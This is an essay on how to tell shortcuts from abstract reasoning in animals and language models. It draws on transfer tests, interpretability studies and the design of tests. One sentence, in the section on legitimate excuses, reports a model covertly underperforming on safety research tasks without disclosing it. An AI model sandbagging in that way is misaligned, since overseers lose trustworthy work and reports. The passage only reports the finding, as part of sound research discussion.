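A model may generalise to new cases of its training task without learning the law behind them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with planetary orbits. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Newton's law also applies beyond orbits.

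The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems under Newton's laws, each with up to ten planets, and converted the positions into tokens. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. Its predictions for solar systems outside its training data had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. The model could also continue an orbit accurately for a hundred steps.

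For the transfer test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model to predict the force on a planet instead of its next position. They supplied 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and the model predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of other systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance.

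The task was possible, since a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave good answers from the same examples. The search program recovered Newton's law from those answers every time. The model had learned what usually happens but not the principle that explains it, like the New Caledonian crows, which avoided a hole whether or not it had a base to hold the food.

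Vafa and colleagues say that the model behaves as if it has a different law for each sample, but this may read too much into the formulas. A program that searches for a short formula to fit noisy answers will return one, and the formula may differ between samples even if the model produces all the answers by one flawed method. The poor force predictions are stronger evidence than the strange formulas.

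The researchers also gave three general-purpose models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions from an orbit and ten of the matching force values, without telling them that the values were forces. Most of their predictions for the missing values were poor. These models certainly had Newton's law in their training text, so they failed to recognise where it applied. The test was small, and all three models date from 2025 or earlier.

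Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how Vafa's group had presented the data. That group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, which made neighbouring positions as unrelated as two random words, and the model never fully learned which bins were close together. Without accurate distances, it could not have worked out the force. Liu's team therefore used ordinary coordinates and added noise in training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use, and measured how accurately they could read physical quantities from its internal activity.

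| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a long record, the network fitted an ellipse as Kepler had. With two positions, it calculated the force. The mathematics suggests why:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network given only two positions must work out the acceleration, which is force divided by mass, to predict well. With a hundred positions, it can continue the curve instead, which gave better predictions in these experiments. The network learned whatever helped most with the task, and the training never rewarded Vafa's model for finding forces.

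This is encouraging for the rich view, because it shows that an ordinary transformer can come to represent a force without being told about forces. But the researchers had to know that two positions were enough. All their simulations also used the same value for the sun's pull, so the network could not have learned how the force depends on mass. Fine-tuning the two-position network on forces in systems with suns of different masses would show whether it had learned anything like Newton's law.

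### From small models to large ones

Most of these experiments used models thousands of times smaller than current ones, trained on much narrower data. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) gives a reason for caution in applying their failures to large models. It compares pretrained video models with two trained from scratch on the test material. The two trained from scratch fitted that material more closely but failed with unfamiliar poses and scenes that the pretrained models could handle. A model trained only on one narrow task may generalise badly because its training data covered so little else.

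Retraining a large model for every deleted sentence would take far too much computation. Dai and colleagues used about 5,700 hours of processor time to train 270 small models just to check their method. They cite evidence that training data affect small and large models in similar ways, but also evidence that the most influential text shares fewer words with the question as models grow.

In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion weights. The training passages that most influenced the smaller models often just shared words with the question, while those that most influenced the larger models tended to share its theme. Passages that gave the key phrases in the opposite order had almost no influence, which fits the reversal curse.

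Laura Ruis and colleagues used the method to compare recall with reasoning. They searched five million training documents for those that most influenced the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. For factual questions, the answer often appeared in the most influential documents. For simple mathematics problems, it rarely appeared there for the smaller model and never for the larger one. The most influential documents for these problems tended to show how to solve that kind of problem, for example with a formula or code, and the same documents influenced the answers to many problems with different numbers.

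That is evidence against models retrieving stored answers, but it is compatible with Kambhampati's approximate retrieval, since a model could retrieve a procedure and apply it to new numbers. The search also covered only a small sample of the training text, so an answer could have been in a document outside that sample.

OLMoTrace, released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2025, finds word-for-word matches between an answer from one of the institute's open models and that model's full training data. It searches trillions of tokens within seconds. A match shows that the model could have copied a passage, but a search for exact wording cannot detect approximate retrieval.

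## What does a failure show?

An animal or a model that fails a transfer test may know the rule and fail for some other reason, so the failure does not prove a lean explanation of its earlier success. Psychologists ran into this problem when they tested dogs for object permanence, the knowledge that an object still exists while out of sight.

In the invisible displacement task, an experimenter puts a reward in a small container, moves the container behind a screen, secretly leaves the reward there, and then shows that the container is empty. Children search behind the screen by about age two. Dogs did poorly, and early researchers concluded that they lacked object permanence. In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz attribute this poor performance to the task, because dogs tend to follow the container instead of the reward.

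Another version does not use the moving container. Dogs watched food go into one of two boxes at the ends of a beam. Then either the experimenter turned the beam or the owner led the dog around it.

| What happened next | Correct searches |
|---|---|
| Beam made a half-turn | 34% |
| Beam made a quarter-turn | 82% |
| Beam made a quarter-turn behind a barrier | 53% |
| Dog walked half-way round the still beam | 81% |

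After a half-turn, the boxes have swapped places and the scene looks the same as before. A dog that returns to where it saw the food go in will find the empty box, which explains why the dogs did worse than chance. After a quarter-turn, neither box is in that place, so returning there doesn't lead the dog to the empty box. The result with the barrier suggests that the dogs were not using smell or signals from the experimenter.

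The dogs might simply have kept watching the box that had come to signal food. *What do dogs know about hidden objects?* (2009) describes a test of this idea in which a barrier or darkness hid the boxes for a while before the search. Some dogs became much less accurate, but others did not, so watching the box cannot explain every dog's success.

Other tests require no search. In *Dogs' expectations about occlusion events* (2023), Völter, Tomašić and colleagues showed 14 dogs an animated ball rolling behind a narrow pole. The dogs looked longer, and their pupils were larger, when the ball did not come out the other side. *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, a review of the field, reports similar reactions when a screen seemed to pass through a hidden object. But expecting a ball to reappear is easier than working out where someone has moved it, and Völter and colleagues still describe dogs' ability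 to solve invisible displacement as controversial.

### Competence and performance

Performance is how well a system does on a given test. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under fair conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and an anxious student may perform badly despite having it. They argue that language model researchers are alert to the first possibility but tend to neglect the second.

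How strongly a failure suggests that a subject lacks an ability depends on how often subjects with that ability fail. Suppose half the animals in a group know a rule. On a confusing test, only 40% of those animals pass, and 10% of the others pass by luck. An animal that fails still has a 40% chance of knowing the rule. If 90% of the animals that know the rule pass a clearer test, and 10% of the others still pass by luck, an animal that fails has only a 10% chance of knowing it.

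A particular lean explanation has to predict which mistakes the subject will make; even a convincing failure is not enough to establish it. For example, the rule "return to where the food went in" predicts scores below chance after a half-turn.

### Comparing other minds with an idealised human

A test can also set a standard that people rarely meet. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, calls this mistake anthropofabulation. It combines two biases: defining an ability by its human version and exaggerating how well people usually perform.

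Buckner's main example is the dispute over whether animals understand other minds. Penn and Povinelli require an animal to represent mental states and reason about them across very different situations. Yet Povinelli has conceded that people do not rely on this ability in most of their everyday social interactions. Buckner adds that a representation need not be very reliable to be useful. A low-ranking animal that flees at the faintest sign of a dominant's anger will often be wrong, but fleeing needlessly does it little harm, whereas missing a warning could be fatal.

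As a remedy, he revives a principle from the philosopher David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that an explanation of a mental operation common to people and animals must apply to both. Researchers who reject a chimpanzee's success because a simple cue could explain it should therefore ask whether the same cue could explain a child's. They should also test both under similar conditions, since many experiments have compared children who had a parent nearby with captive apes who did not.

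Hume's principle does not show that any animal has the disputed ability. Researchers who want to know what is unique to humans may have good reason to study the most demanding version of that ability. Buckner accepts that this version is worth studying but objects to treating it as the only genuine one. The students tested with the inverted trap tubes would also have failed by the standard once applied to Megan the chimpanzee.

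*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* extends the charge to neural networks, arguing that critics examine the machine's score closely but rarely examine the human score it is compared with. Logic problems are a good place to check how well people do. Take the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises, since the same reasoning would make dogs flowers. In 1983 the psychologist Jonathan Evans and his colleagues asked people to judge arguments with believable or unbelievable conclusions. The table shows how often people accepted each kind.

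| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

Both logic and belief affected people's answers. Psychologists call the influence of belief a content effect. In 2022 Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported similar effects in language models, which also reasoned better when the logical answer agreed with common knowledge.

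Few people would conclude from the 71% that humans cannot reason logically, so a model making the same mistake does not show that it cannot. The mistake also does not show that models reason as people do, because a model could have learned the bias from human-written text.

### What can hide a model's ability

Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of obstacle that can make a competent model fail. The first is an auxiliary task demand, something a test requires beyond the ability it is meant to measure.

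Voudouris and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers. A model receives numbers as tokens, which may be split in unhelpful places. A program that cuts numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left, turns 2415306 + 318472 into 241|530|6 + 318|472. The last token of the first number holds only the units, while the last token of the second holds hundreds, tens and units. Starting from the right gives 2|415|306 + 318|472, so 306 lines up with 472 and 415 with 318. They report that cutting numbers from the right can greatly improve models' answers. The arithmetic is the same either way, so much of the original failure came from the format.

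In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether such demands affect weaker models more, as they seem to affect younger children more. They measured each of four abilities in two ways, one more demanding than the other.

| Ability | More demanding | Less demanding |
|---|---|---|
| Completing digit grids | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the listed answers |
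| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right answer and the tempting one |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Answer a question about which word comes next | Read off the word's probability directly |
| Recognising grammatical sentences | Say which of two sentences is better | Compare the two sentences' probabilities |

In one question of the second type, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat is $3, but the correct answer is $1.50.

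Models did better with the less demanding methods, and the gap was largest for models with fewer weights or less training. A low score from a small model is therefore especially weak evidence that it lacks an ability. Some of the gap on the reasoning tasks could come from guessing, because a guess is right half the time when a model chooses between two answers but almost never when it has to write the answer itself. The grammar comparison avoids this problem, since guessing scores 50% with both methods.

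Millière and Rathkopf's second obstacle is too little computation. They ran an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. One question asked what was too big when someone putting glow sticks in jars had to buy larger jars. With the same weights, the model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more. The standard ARC-AGI-3 set-up imposed a similar handicap by deleting a model's reasoning between moves.

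The third obstacle is interference inside the model. A network may have learned a general method for modular addition while its memorised answers still disrupt the output. A critic could call this competence merely fragile. Millière and Rathkopf reply that researchers can isolate the general method from the process that interferes with it. This defence works only where someone has found the method inside the network, because a network without it could give the same wrong answers.

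They also warn against mechanistic chauvinism, which is dismissing a successful strategy because people do not use it. A model that adds by an unfamiliar but general method can still add. Claude's rule of sorting colours by their digit codes was poor because it was fragile, and would have been just as poor if a person had thought of it.

### The puzzles that reasoning models could not finish

In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether a failure was due to poor reasoning or to the demands of the test. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, rearranging blocks, and ferrying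 pairs of people across a river with limits on who could be together.

Models without extended reasoning did as well as reasoning models, or better, on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, but neither kind could solve the large ones. As the puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models failed completely, these models began to write less working, although they were far from their limit of 64,000 tokens. Giving them an explicit algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

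*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, objected that some puzzles were impossible, that the models had limited room to answer, and that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty. The first objection is correct. A boat for three cannot carry six or more pairs across the river under these rules, so a model's failure on such a puzzle shows nothing. But the objection does not explain failures on the puzzles that have solutions.

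The other two objections are easiest to assess with the Tower of Hanoi, which needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks. The table assumes ten tokens per move. Its last two columns give the chance of a perfect solution if the model gets each move right 99% or 99.9% of the time, independently of the others.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Perfect at 99% per move | Perfect at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
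| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Almost 0 | 0.03% |

On these assumptions, the token limit makes 13 disks impossible but is easily enough for ten. Occasional slips better explain a collapse at smaller sizes. A model that used the same method throughout, with a constant 1% error rate, would usually succeed with five disks but almost never with ten.

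Slips do not explain why the models wrote out less reasoning for harder puzzles. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* suggests that models have some awareness of their own limits, so they may have cut their answers short when they expected a very long list of moves. That is plausible, but Shojaee's results could also mean that the models could no longer work out how to proceed.

Asking for a short program that prints the moves would remove the need for a long answer. But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, and a model could reproduce the program from its training text. A better test would change the puzzle's rules and ask for a program. If the models wrote correct programs for the changed puzzle but still failed to list its moves, their difficulty would lie in carrying out the method. The original experiment shows an important limitation, that reasoning models from early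 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures in text, but it does not show that they lacked the method.

### When is an excuse legitimate?

An animal may also fail because it does not try. For example, it may recognise itself in a mirror but have no interest in removing a mark from its body. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing this in its output.

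There are so many possible excuses that a defender of the rich view can explain away any failure. An excuse invented after each failure is no better than a behaviour rule invented after each success. An excuse is legitimate only if it predicts that the subject will succeed once the experimenter removes the demand blamed for the failure, and someone then tests that prediction.

The excuse for the dogs passed this test because the quarter-turn raised their scores. The claim that GPT-4 had trouble counting letters in the shuffled alphabet also passed, because its score rose when it could use code. Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 where the moved blank was in the digit grids, and its answers ruled out the excuse that it could not find the blank.

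When experimenters remove a demand from a task, they must not give away the answer. The hint about the transparent bag of popcorn nearly gave it away. Worked examples in a prompt can do the same, because the model may learn the rule from them. If the subject then succeeds, the experimenter still has to check that the success does not depend on a shortcut.

Researchers can also impose the demand on subjects that usually succeed. Dogs have often done better than apes at finding food by following a person's pointing gesture, but experimenters usually keep a barrier between themselves and the apes for safety. Clark and Leavens (2019), in *Testing dogs in ape-like conditions*, therefore tested dogs inside a child's playpen. In one study, the barrier did not affect how well the dogs used the gesture, but dogs behind it more often made no choice. In the other, dogs behind the barrier did no better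 than chance. The barrier may account for some of the apes' poor results, but how much is unclear because its effect differed between the two studies.

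## Can a simple learning rule produce reasoning, and can we see it inside a model?

Millière and Rathkopf's defence of a model that fails depends on someone finding a general method inside it. Some people think there is no point in looking. They argue that a language model learns by association, through small corrections to its predictions, and that such a system can only end up with associations.

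In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) agree that neural networks learn through "simple associative feedback mechanisms", but they do not agree that this limits the networks to associations. They gave language models a task in which people learn from examples what a made-up word such as "wudsy" means, which might be "blue or small, but not both". The models matched people's behaviour at least as well as the best earlier theories, which had logical concepts built in.

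### The Rescorla–Wagner rule as gradient descent

The comparison with animal learning is mathematically exact for the simplest networks. Gradient descent is a method of training that changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Take a network with a single layer, which predicts an outcome by adding up the strengths of the cues present. Let x be 1 for a cue that is present and 0 for one that is absent. The Rescorla–Wagner rule then follows in three lines:

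1. The squared error is E = ½(λ − ΣVⱼxⱼ)².
2. Its slope for cue i is ∂E/∂Vᵢ = −(λ − ΣVⱼxⱼ)xᵢ.
3. A step down the slope is ΔVᵢ = −αβ × ∂E/∂Vᵢ = αβ(λ − ΣVⱼxⱼ)xᵢ.

In the blocking example, the error was 6.25 when the light first joined the noise, so the slope was −6.25 for both cues and they gained equally. Cues with different values of α change in steps of different sizes.

Engineers know this as the delta rule, and *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) derives it from the squared error in the same way. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) credits Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto with showing in 1981 that the delta rule is the same as the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

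Developers also train language models by gradient descent. The usual measure of error is different, but the correction to the model's output is again the difference between what happened and what the model predicted. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.3, training pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − 0.3, or 0.7.

### What extra layers change

A language model has many layers, which affects what the rule can learn. Suppose a network receives two pictures, each red or green, and must output 1 when they match and 0 when they don't. A one-layer network adds up the strengths of the cues present, and there are four possible cues: left red, left green, right red and right green. The two matching displays together contain each cue once, and so do the two non-matching displays. Whatever the cue strengths, the network's outputs for the two matching displays therefore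 have the same total as its outputs for the two non-matching ones. The task requires totals of 2 and 0, so a one-layer network cannot learn it.

With a middle layer, training can create new cues. One unit might learn to respond only when both pictures are red, and another only when both are green. These units solve the task but fail with two blue pictures. Other units might compare the pictures whatever their colour, which would also work with blue. Gradient descent can produce either solution, so we can't tell from the learning rule alone which one a network has.

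Loo and colleagues note that even critics of neural networks have long accepted that the networks can carry out logical operations in principle. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed how to build "and", "or" and "not" from simple artificial neurons. The disagreement is about whether ordinary training produces such solutions.

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, compare training to aerodynamics, which constrains all birds but allows them to fly in different ways. The training task still affects how a model performs. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% if it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. Researchers have to study a model's behaviour or look inside it to find out what method it uses.

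### Finding a variable and changing it

Models that play the board game Othello show why looking inside a model takes two steps. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from millions of randomly generated games. The model never saw a board or the rules, but nearly all the moves it predicted were legal. Either it kept track of which discs were where, or it had learned which moves tend to follow others.

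The researchers first used a probe, a small program trained to read a variable from a model's internal activity. Their probe gave the wrong contents for 1.7% of squares, compared with about 25% when they trained it on a network with random weights.

A good probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. In Othello, the moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could work out the board from a stored list of moves alone. Li's team therefore also changed the model's activity until the probe read a disc of the opposite colour on one square, and then checked which moves the model predicted. The predictions mostly changed to fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced it. The model was evidently using something like a board to choose its moves.

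In 2024 another group reported that the Othello model tracked the board with many local rules, each covering a particular arrangement of discs. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned an Othello model to output whole boards. Its boards often had wrong squares but allowed the same next moves as the true boards. These findings are compatible with Li's intervention, since a model can use a partial board assembled from many small rules, but they count against the stronger claim that the model had learned the game as a person would describe it.

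### Abstract rules in a language model

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a rule similar to those given to the zebra finches. The prompt contained two examples of either ABA ("lamp fork lamp") or ABB ("fork lamp lamp"), and the model had to complete a third example made of new words. Meta's Llama3-70B was right 95% of the time. An ordinary induction circuit could not have done this, because the new words had no earlier copies to match.

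To find the mechanism, the researchers copied activity from one prompt into another, a technique called activation patching. The word "lamp" comes last in both examples above, but it plays role A in one and role B in the other. If copying the activity at that word makes the model follow the other rule, the activity must carry the word's role as well as its identity. Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that work in sequence:

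1. Heads in early layers compare the words in each example and mark the last one as an A or a B.
2. Heads in middle layers use these marks to predict which role comes next in the unfinished example.
3. Heads in later layers fetch the word that fills that role.

Yang and colleagues call the marks symbols. They suggest that the early heads pass on whether the last word repeats the first or the second. Such a mark means the same thing whatever the words are, which is what a rich explanation requires, even if, as a sceptic could argue, it records only position. The evidence is strong for this task, but the task is very simple.

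In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) then showed directly that one learning rule can produce either kind of solution. They trained small transformers on the same two patterns. In one condition, any word could play either role. In another, half the words appeared only as A and half only as B, so a network could identify the rule from the last word of the example without comparing words.

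To test for symbols, they replaced the mark for A with the mark for B, or the reverse, and measured how often the network switched to the answer the other rule would give.

| Training words | Accuracy on ordinary test items | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Any word in either role | Near perfect | 98% |
| Every word tied to one role | Near perfect | Almost none |

A conflict item could sometimes distinguish the two networks when ordinary test scores could not. When Li and Webb reversed the words' roles, networks trained on a small vocabulary of tied words failed, but those trained on a larger vocabulary succeeded.

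More varied training helped, as it had with the pigeons. With a vocabulary of 100 words, 5% of answers switched after training on two rules and 95% after training on ten. The design of the network mattered much less, and even networks without attention heads developed the same signs of symbols.

### Sums without carrying

The results for arithmetic are less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how Llama3-8B and three other models answer problems such as 226 − 68 without writing out intermediate steps. They took one part of the model at a time, replaced its activity with that same part's activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17, and noted which replacements changed the answer. The parts they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it got right.

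A probe could read the correct answer only from about halfway through the layers onward. In those later layers, about 200 neurons per layer accounted for most of the computation, and the researchers could match 91% of these to a simple pattern. One neuron was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to even numbers or to particular remainders. No single neuron is enough to produce 158, but their small contributions can add up to make it the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

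The researchers tested this by silencing all the neurons that followed one kind of pattern. On problems that fitted the pattern, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, but it fell less on problems that did not fit. However, these were patterns that people would recognise, and the researchers acknowledge that the models may divide up the work differently. The models also received most numbers as single tokens, which makes it hard to work digit by digit as people do.

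Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a more organised version of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they built a simplified copy of the model from 30 million "features", units that are often easier to interpret than neurons, and traced which features influenced which others. For 36 + 59, one path produced an estimate near 92. Another used the stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, and the two paths together produced the answer, 95.

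When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but their trace of the answer showed the same two paths as before. Claude had learned to explain addition from human explanations in its training text, which describe a different method from the one it had learned to use. The rules that models stated in the ConceptARC experiments may likewise not describe how the models reached their answers.

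The feature for 6 plus 9, a stored addition fact, also helped Claude with a problem that looked nothing like "36 + 59". Claude was completing a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so adding 36 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead.

### From Dallas to Austin

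Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". Claude could have identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital, or it could have learned that Austin often appears near Dallas in text about capitals.

The trace showed both. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with those for "capital" to favour Austin, but there was also a direct link from Dallas to Austin. To test whether the Texas features affected the answer, the researchers suppressed them and activated those for California. Claude then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still said Dallas. The answer therefore depended on the intermediate step, and the direct link alone was too weak to keep the answer at Austin.

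This is good evidence for the most literal version of the graded view, since an inference and a shortcut both contributed to the same answer. Scoring the answer only as right or wrong would not have shown that both were involved.

### How much of a model can researchers trace?

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their traces gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published only successes, so the traces show that a model can reason in steps but not how often it does. Their diagrams describe a simplified copy of the model, so each one is a hypothesis about the real model until an intervention confirms it. The method also took the model's attention patterns as given, so it could not explain why information moved from one word to another.

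All the large models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and none of the traces involves a problem as hard as the open ones that AI systems solved in November 2026. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team said that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses on work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

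Cammarata is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the AI company Goodfire, he argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Even if he is right, they would still have to find out how those neurons work together on a particular problem.

Tools for reading a model's intermediate steps are also improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a tool that finds these steps more reliably than earlier ones, though researchers still need interventions to show that the model uses what the tool finds. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so such tools may become more important.

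### Is a large bag of heuristics still lean?

A theorist who favors lean, associative explanations can cite the arithmetic results as support. Each neuron responds to a pattern and makes certain answers more likely, much as a cue makes a response more likely in associative learning, and no part of the model carries out subtraction as a whole. Adding more heuristics would let the model solve more problems without changing what kind of system it is. Llama3-8B also makes mistakes on problems with numbers below 1,000, whereas someone who carried out the school method without slips would make none.

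A rich theorist can answer that the parts of any reasoner look simple individually. People also memorize the sums of single digits, and the school method of addition is to recall them in the right order. Many of the heuristics concern properties of numbers, such as size or remainder, rather than how a problem looks on the page. If the same stored fact works in a sum and in a journal reference, it holds across changes of appearance, which is the usual definition of abstract knowledge in this debate.

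The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of generalisation. Claude's use of 6 plus 9 in a journal reference shows that its knowledge transfers between contexts, which a lean explanation based on how the problem looks does not predict. Unlike carrying, however, ranges and remainders learned for numbers below 1,000 do not extend to longer numbers. On the evidence from these models, the addition facts are abstract enough to count against the lean view, but the method for combining them is not a general procedure for arithmetic.

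## How to build a test that separates shortcuts from abstract reasoning

Researchers can rarely trace how a model reached an answer, so they usually have to infer its method from which answers it gets right and wrong. It would help to give models a text version of the rooks' two-trap tube, where the right choice between the same two traps depended on the rest of the apparatus.

Suppose a marble lies in the middle of a pipe. The pipe's floor has a hole on one side of the marble and is solid on the other. In the prompt, the tester describes the pipe's ends and underside, then asks which way to push the marble to get it out.

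### Write down the rivals and look for the cheapest cue

The experimenter first states each rival explanation precisely enough to predict an answer to every item. In the marble task, the abstract rule is to push the marble towards an open way out. One shortcut is to push it away from the hole, because in stories and puzzles, things that fall into holes usually get lost.

The experimenter should look for the simplest cue that a subject could use to pass, which may be a detail that nobody considered part of the test. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes a 2007 study in which infants watched one puppet help another up a hill and a third push it back down. Most of the infants then reached for the helper. In 2012, another group noticed that the climbing puppet had bounced at the top of the hill in the helping scene but not in the other.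 When they added bounces to the other scene, infants' choices depended on the bouncing. The original team disputed this result, but a replication across 37 laboratories in 2024 found no significant preference for the helper.

### Build three kinds of item

| Kind of item | Left side | Right side | Ends and underside | Abstract rule | "Avoid the hole" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Hole | Solid floor | Ends open, board fixed underneath | Right | Right |
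| Conflict | Hole | Solid floor | Ends plugged, open space underneath | Left | Right |
| Unrelated | Hole with a cap under it | Open hole | Ends plugged, open space underneath | Right | No preference |

The test needs agreement items as well as conflict items, because a model that always pushed the marble towards a hole would get all the conflict items right but fail the agreement items.

The items should be worded the same way except for the facts that matter. The hole (or the open hole, if there are two) should be on the left in half the items of each kind, and the prompt should mention the left side first in half of them. If the hole were always on the left, as in the table's first two rows, the word "plugged" would be enough to show that the answer was "left".

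Removing one cue can create another. *Position* describes how Brannon and Terrace tested whether macaques could judge the number of shapes in a picture. More shapes usually cover more of the picture, so Brannon and Terrace kept the total area of the shapes constant, but this made the shapes smaller in pictures that had more of them. They eventually used seven sets of pictures to address the ways a macaque could succeed without using number.

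Conflict items may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. The experimenter can check for this by asking separately whether a marble can leave through a plugged end, or fall through a hole with nothing beneath it.

### Fix the predictions before running the test

Suppose there are 40 items of each kind, and a model errs on one item in ten whichever method it uses. We would expect a model using the shortcut to get 4 of the 40 conflict items right (10%), and a model using the abstract rule to get 36 right (90%). The experimenter should record these predictions before seeing any answers, along with whether the model may reason at length or run code.

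Each item needs a fresh context so that the model cannot learn the answer from earlier items. The prompt should also offer "either way" and "neither way" as answers, so that not every mistake looks like use of the shortcut.

People should answer the same items. If they also get only 26 of the conflict items right, the wording may be unclear, or people may use the shortcut too. *CogGym* (2026) gives people and models matched trials from psychology experiments. On text tasks, the best model's answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's judgements. When the people were split into two halves, one half's judgements accounted for 93% of the variation in the other's. This measures how closely a model's answers match people's, so a model that made fewer mistakes than people could score lower.

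### What 26 out of 40 could mean

Suppose the model gets 26 conflict items right, or 65%. A model that always used the rule would do this badly about once in 54,000 tests, and one that always used the shortcut would practically never do this well. If the model uses the rule on a share w of the items and the shortcut on the rest, then:

0.9w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.65

w = (0.65 − 0.1) / 0.8 ≈ 0.69

With 40 items, the 95% confidence interval for w runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.85. Narrowing it to ±0.05 would take about 550 items.

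For any score between 4 and 36, some value of w will fit, so the fit is no evidence that the model mixes the two strategies. The other items can test whether it does. The table gives the expected scores out of 40, assuming for simplicity that the two directions are the only possible answers.

| Method | Agreement | Conflict | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the shortcut | 36 | 4 | 20 |
| Always the rule | 36 | 36 | 36 |
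| Rule on 69% of items, shortcut on the rest | 36 | 26 | 31 |
| Rule on 37.5% of items, guessing on the rest | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Always guessing | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A model that only guessed would get 26 or more conflict items right about 4% of the time, so that score alone is weak evidence against guessing. A score of 36 on the agreement items would rule out guessing.

Scores near 36, 26 and 31 would support a mixture of rule and shortcut, but they would not show whether the model switches between the two unpredictably or follows the rule consistently on some items and the shortcut consistently on others. The experimenter can find out by asking each conflict item ten times in fresh contexts, with the model's usual randomness left on. The table shows how many of the 40 items to expect in each range.

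| Correct answers out of ten | Model switches at random | Model follows the rule consistently on 69% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 10.5 | 25.6 |
| 3 to 7 | 29.3 | 2.8 |
| 0 to 2 | 0.2 | 11.6 |

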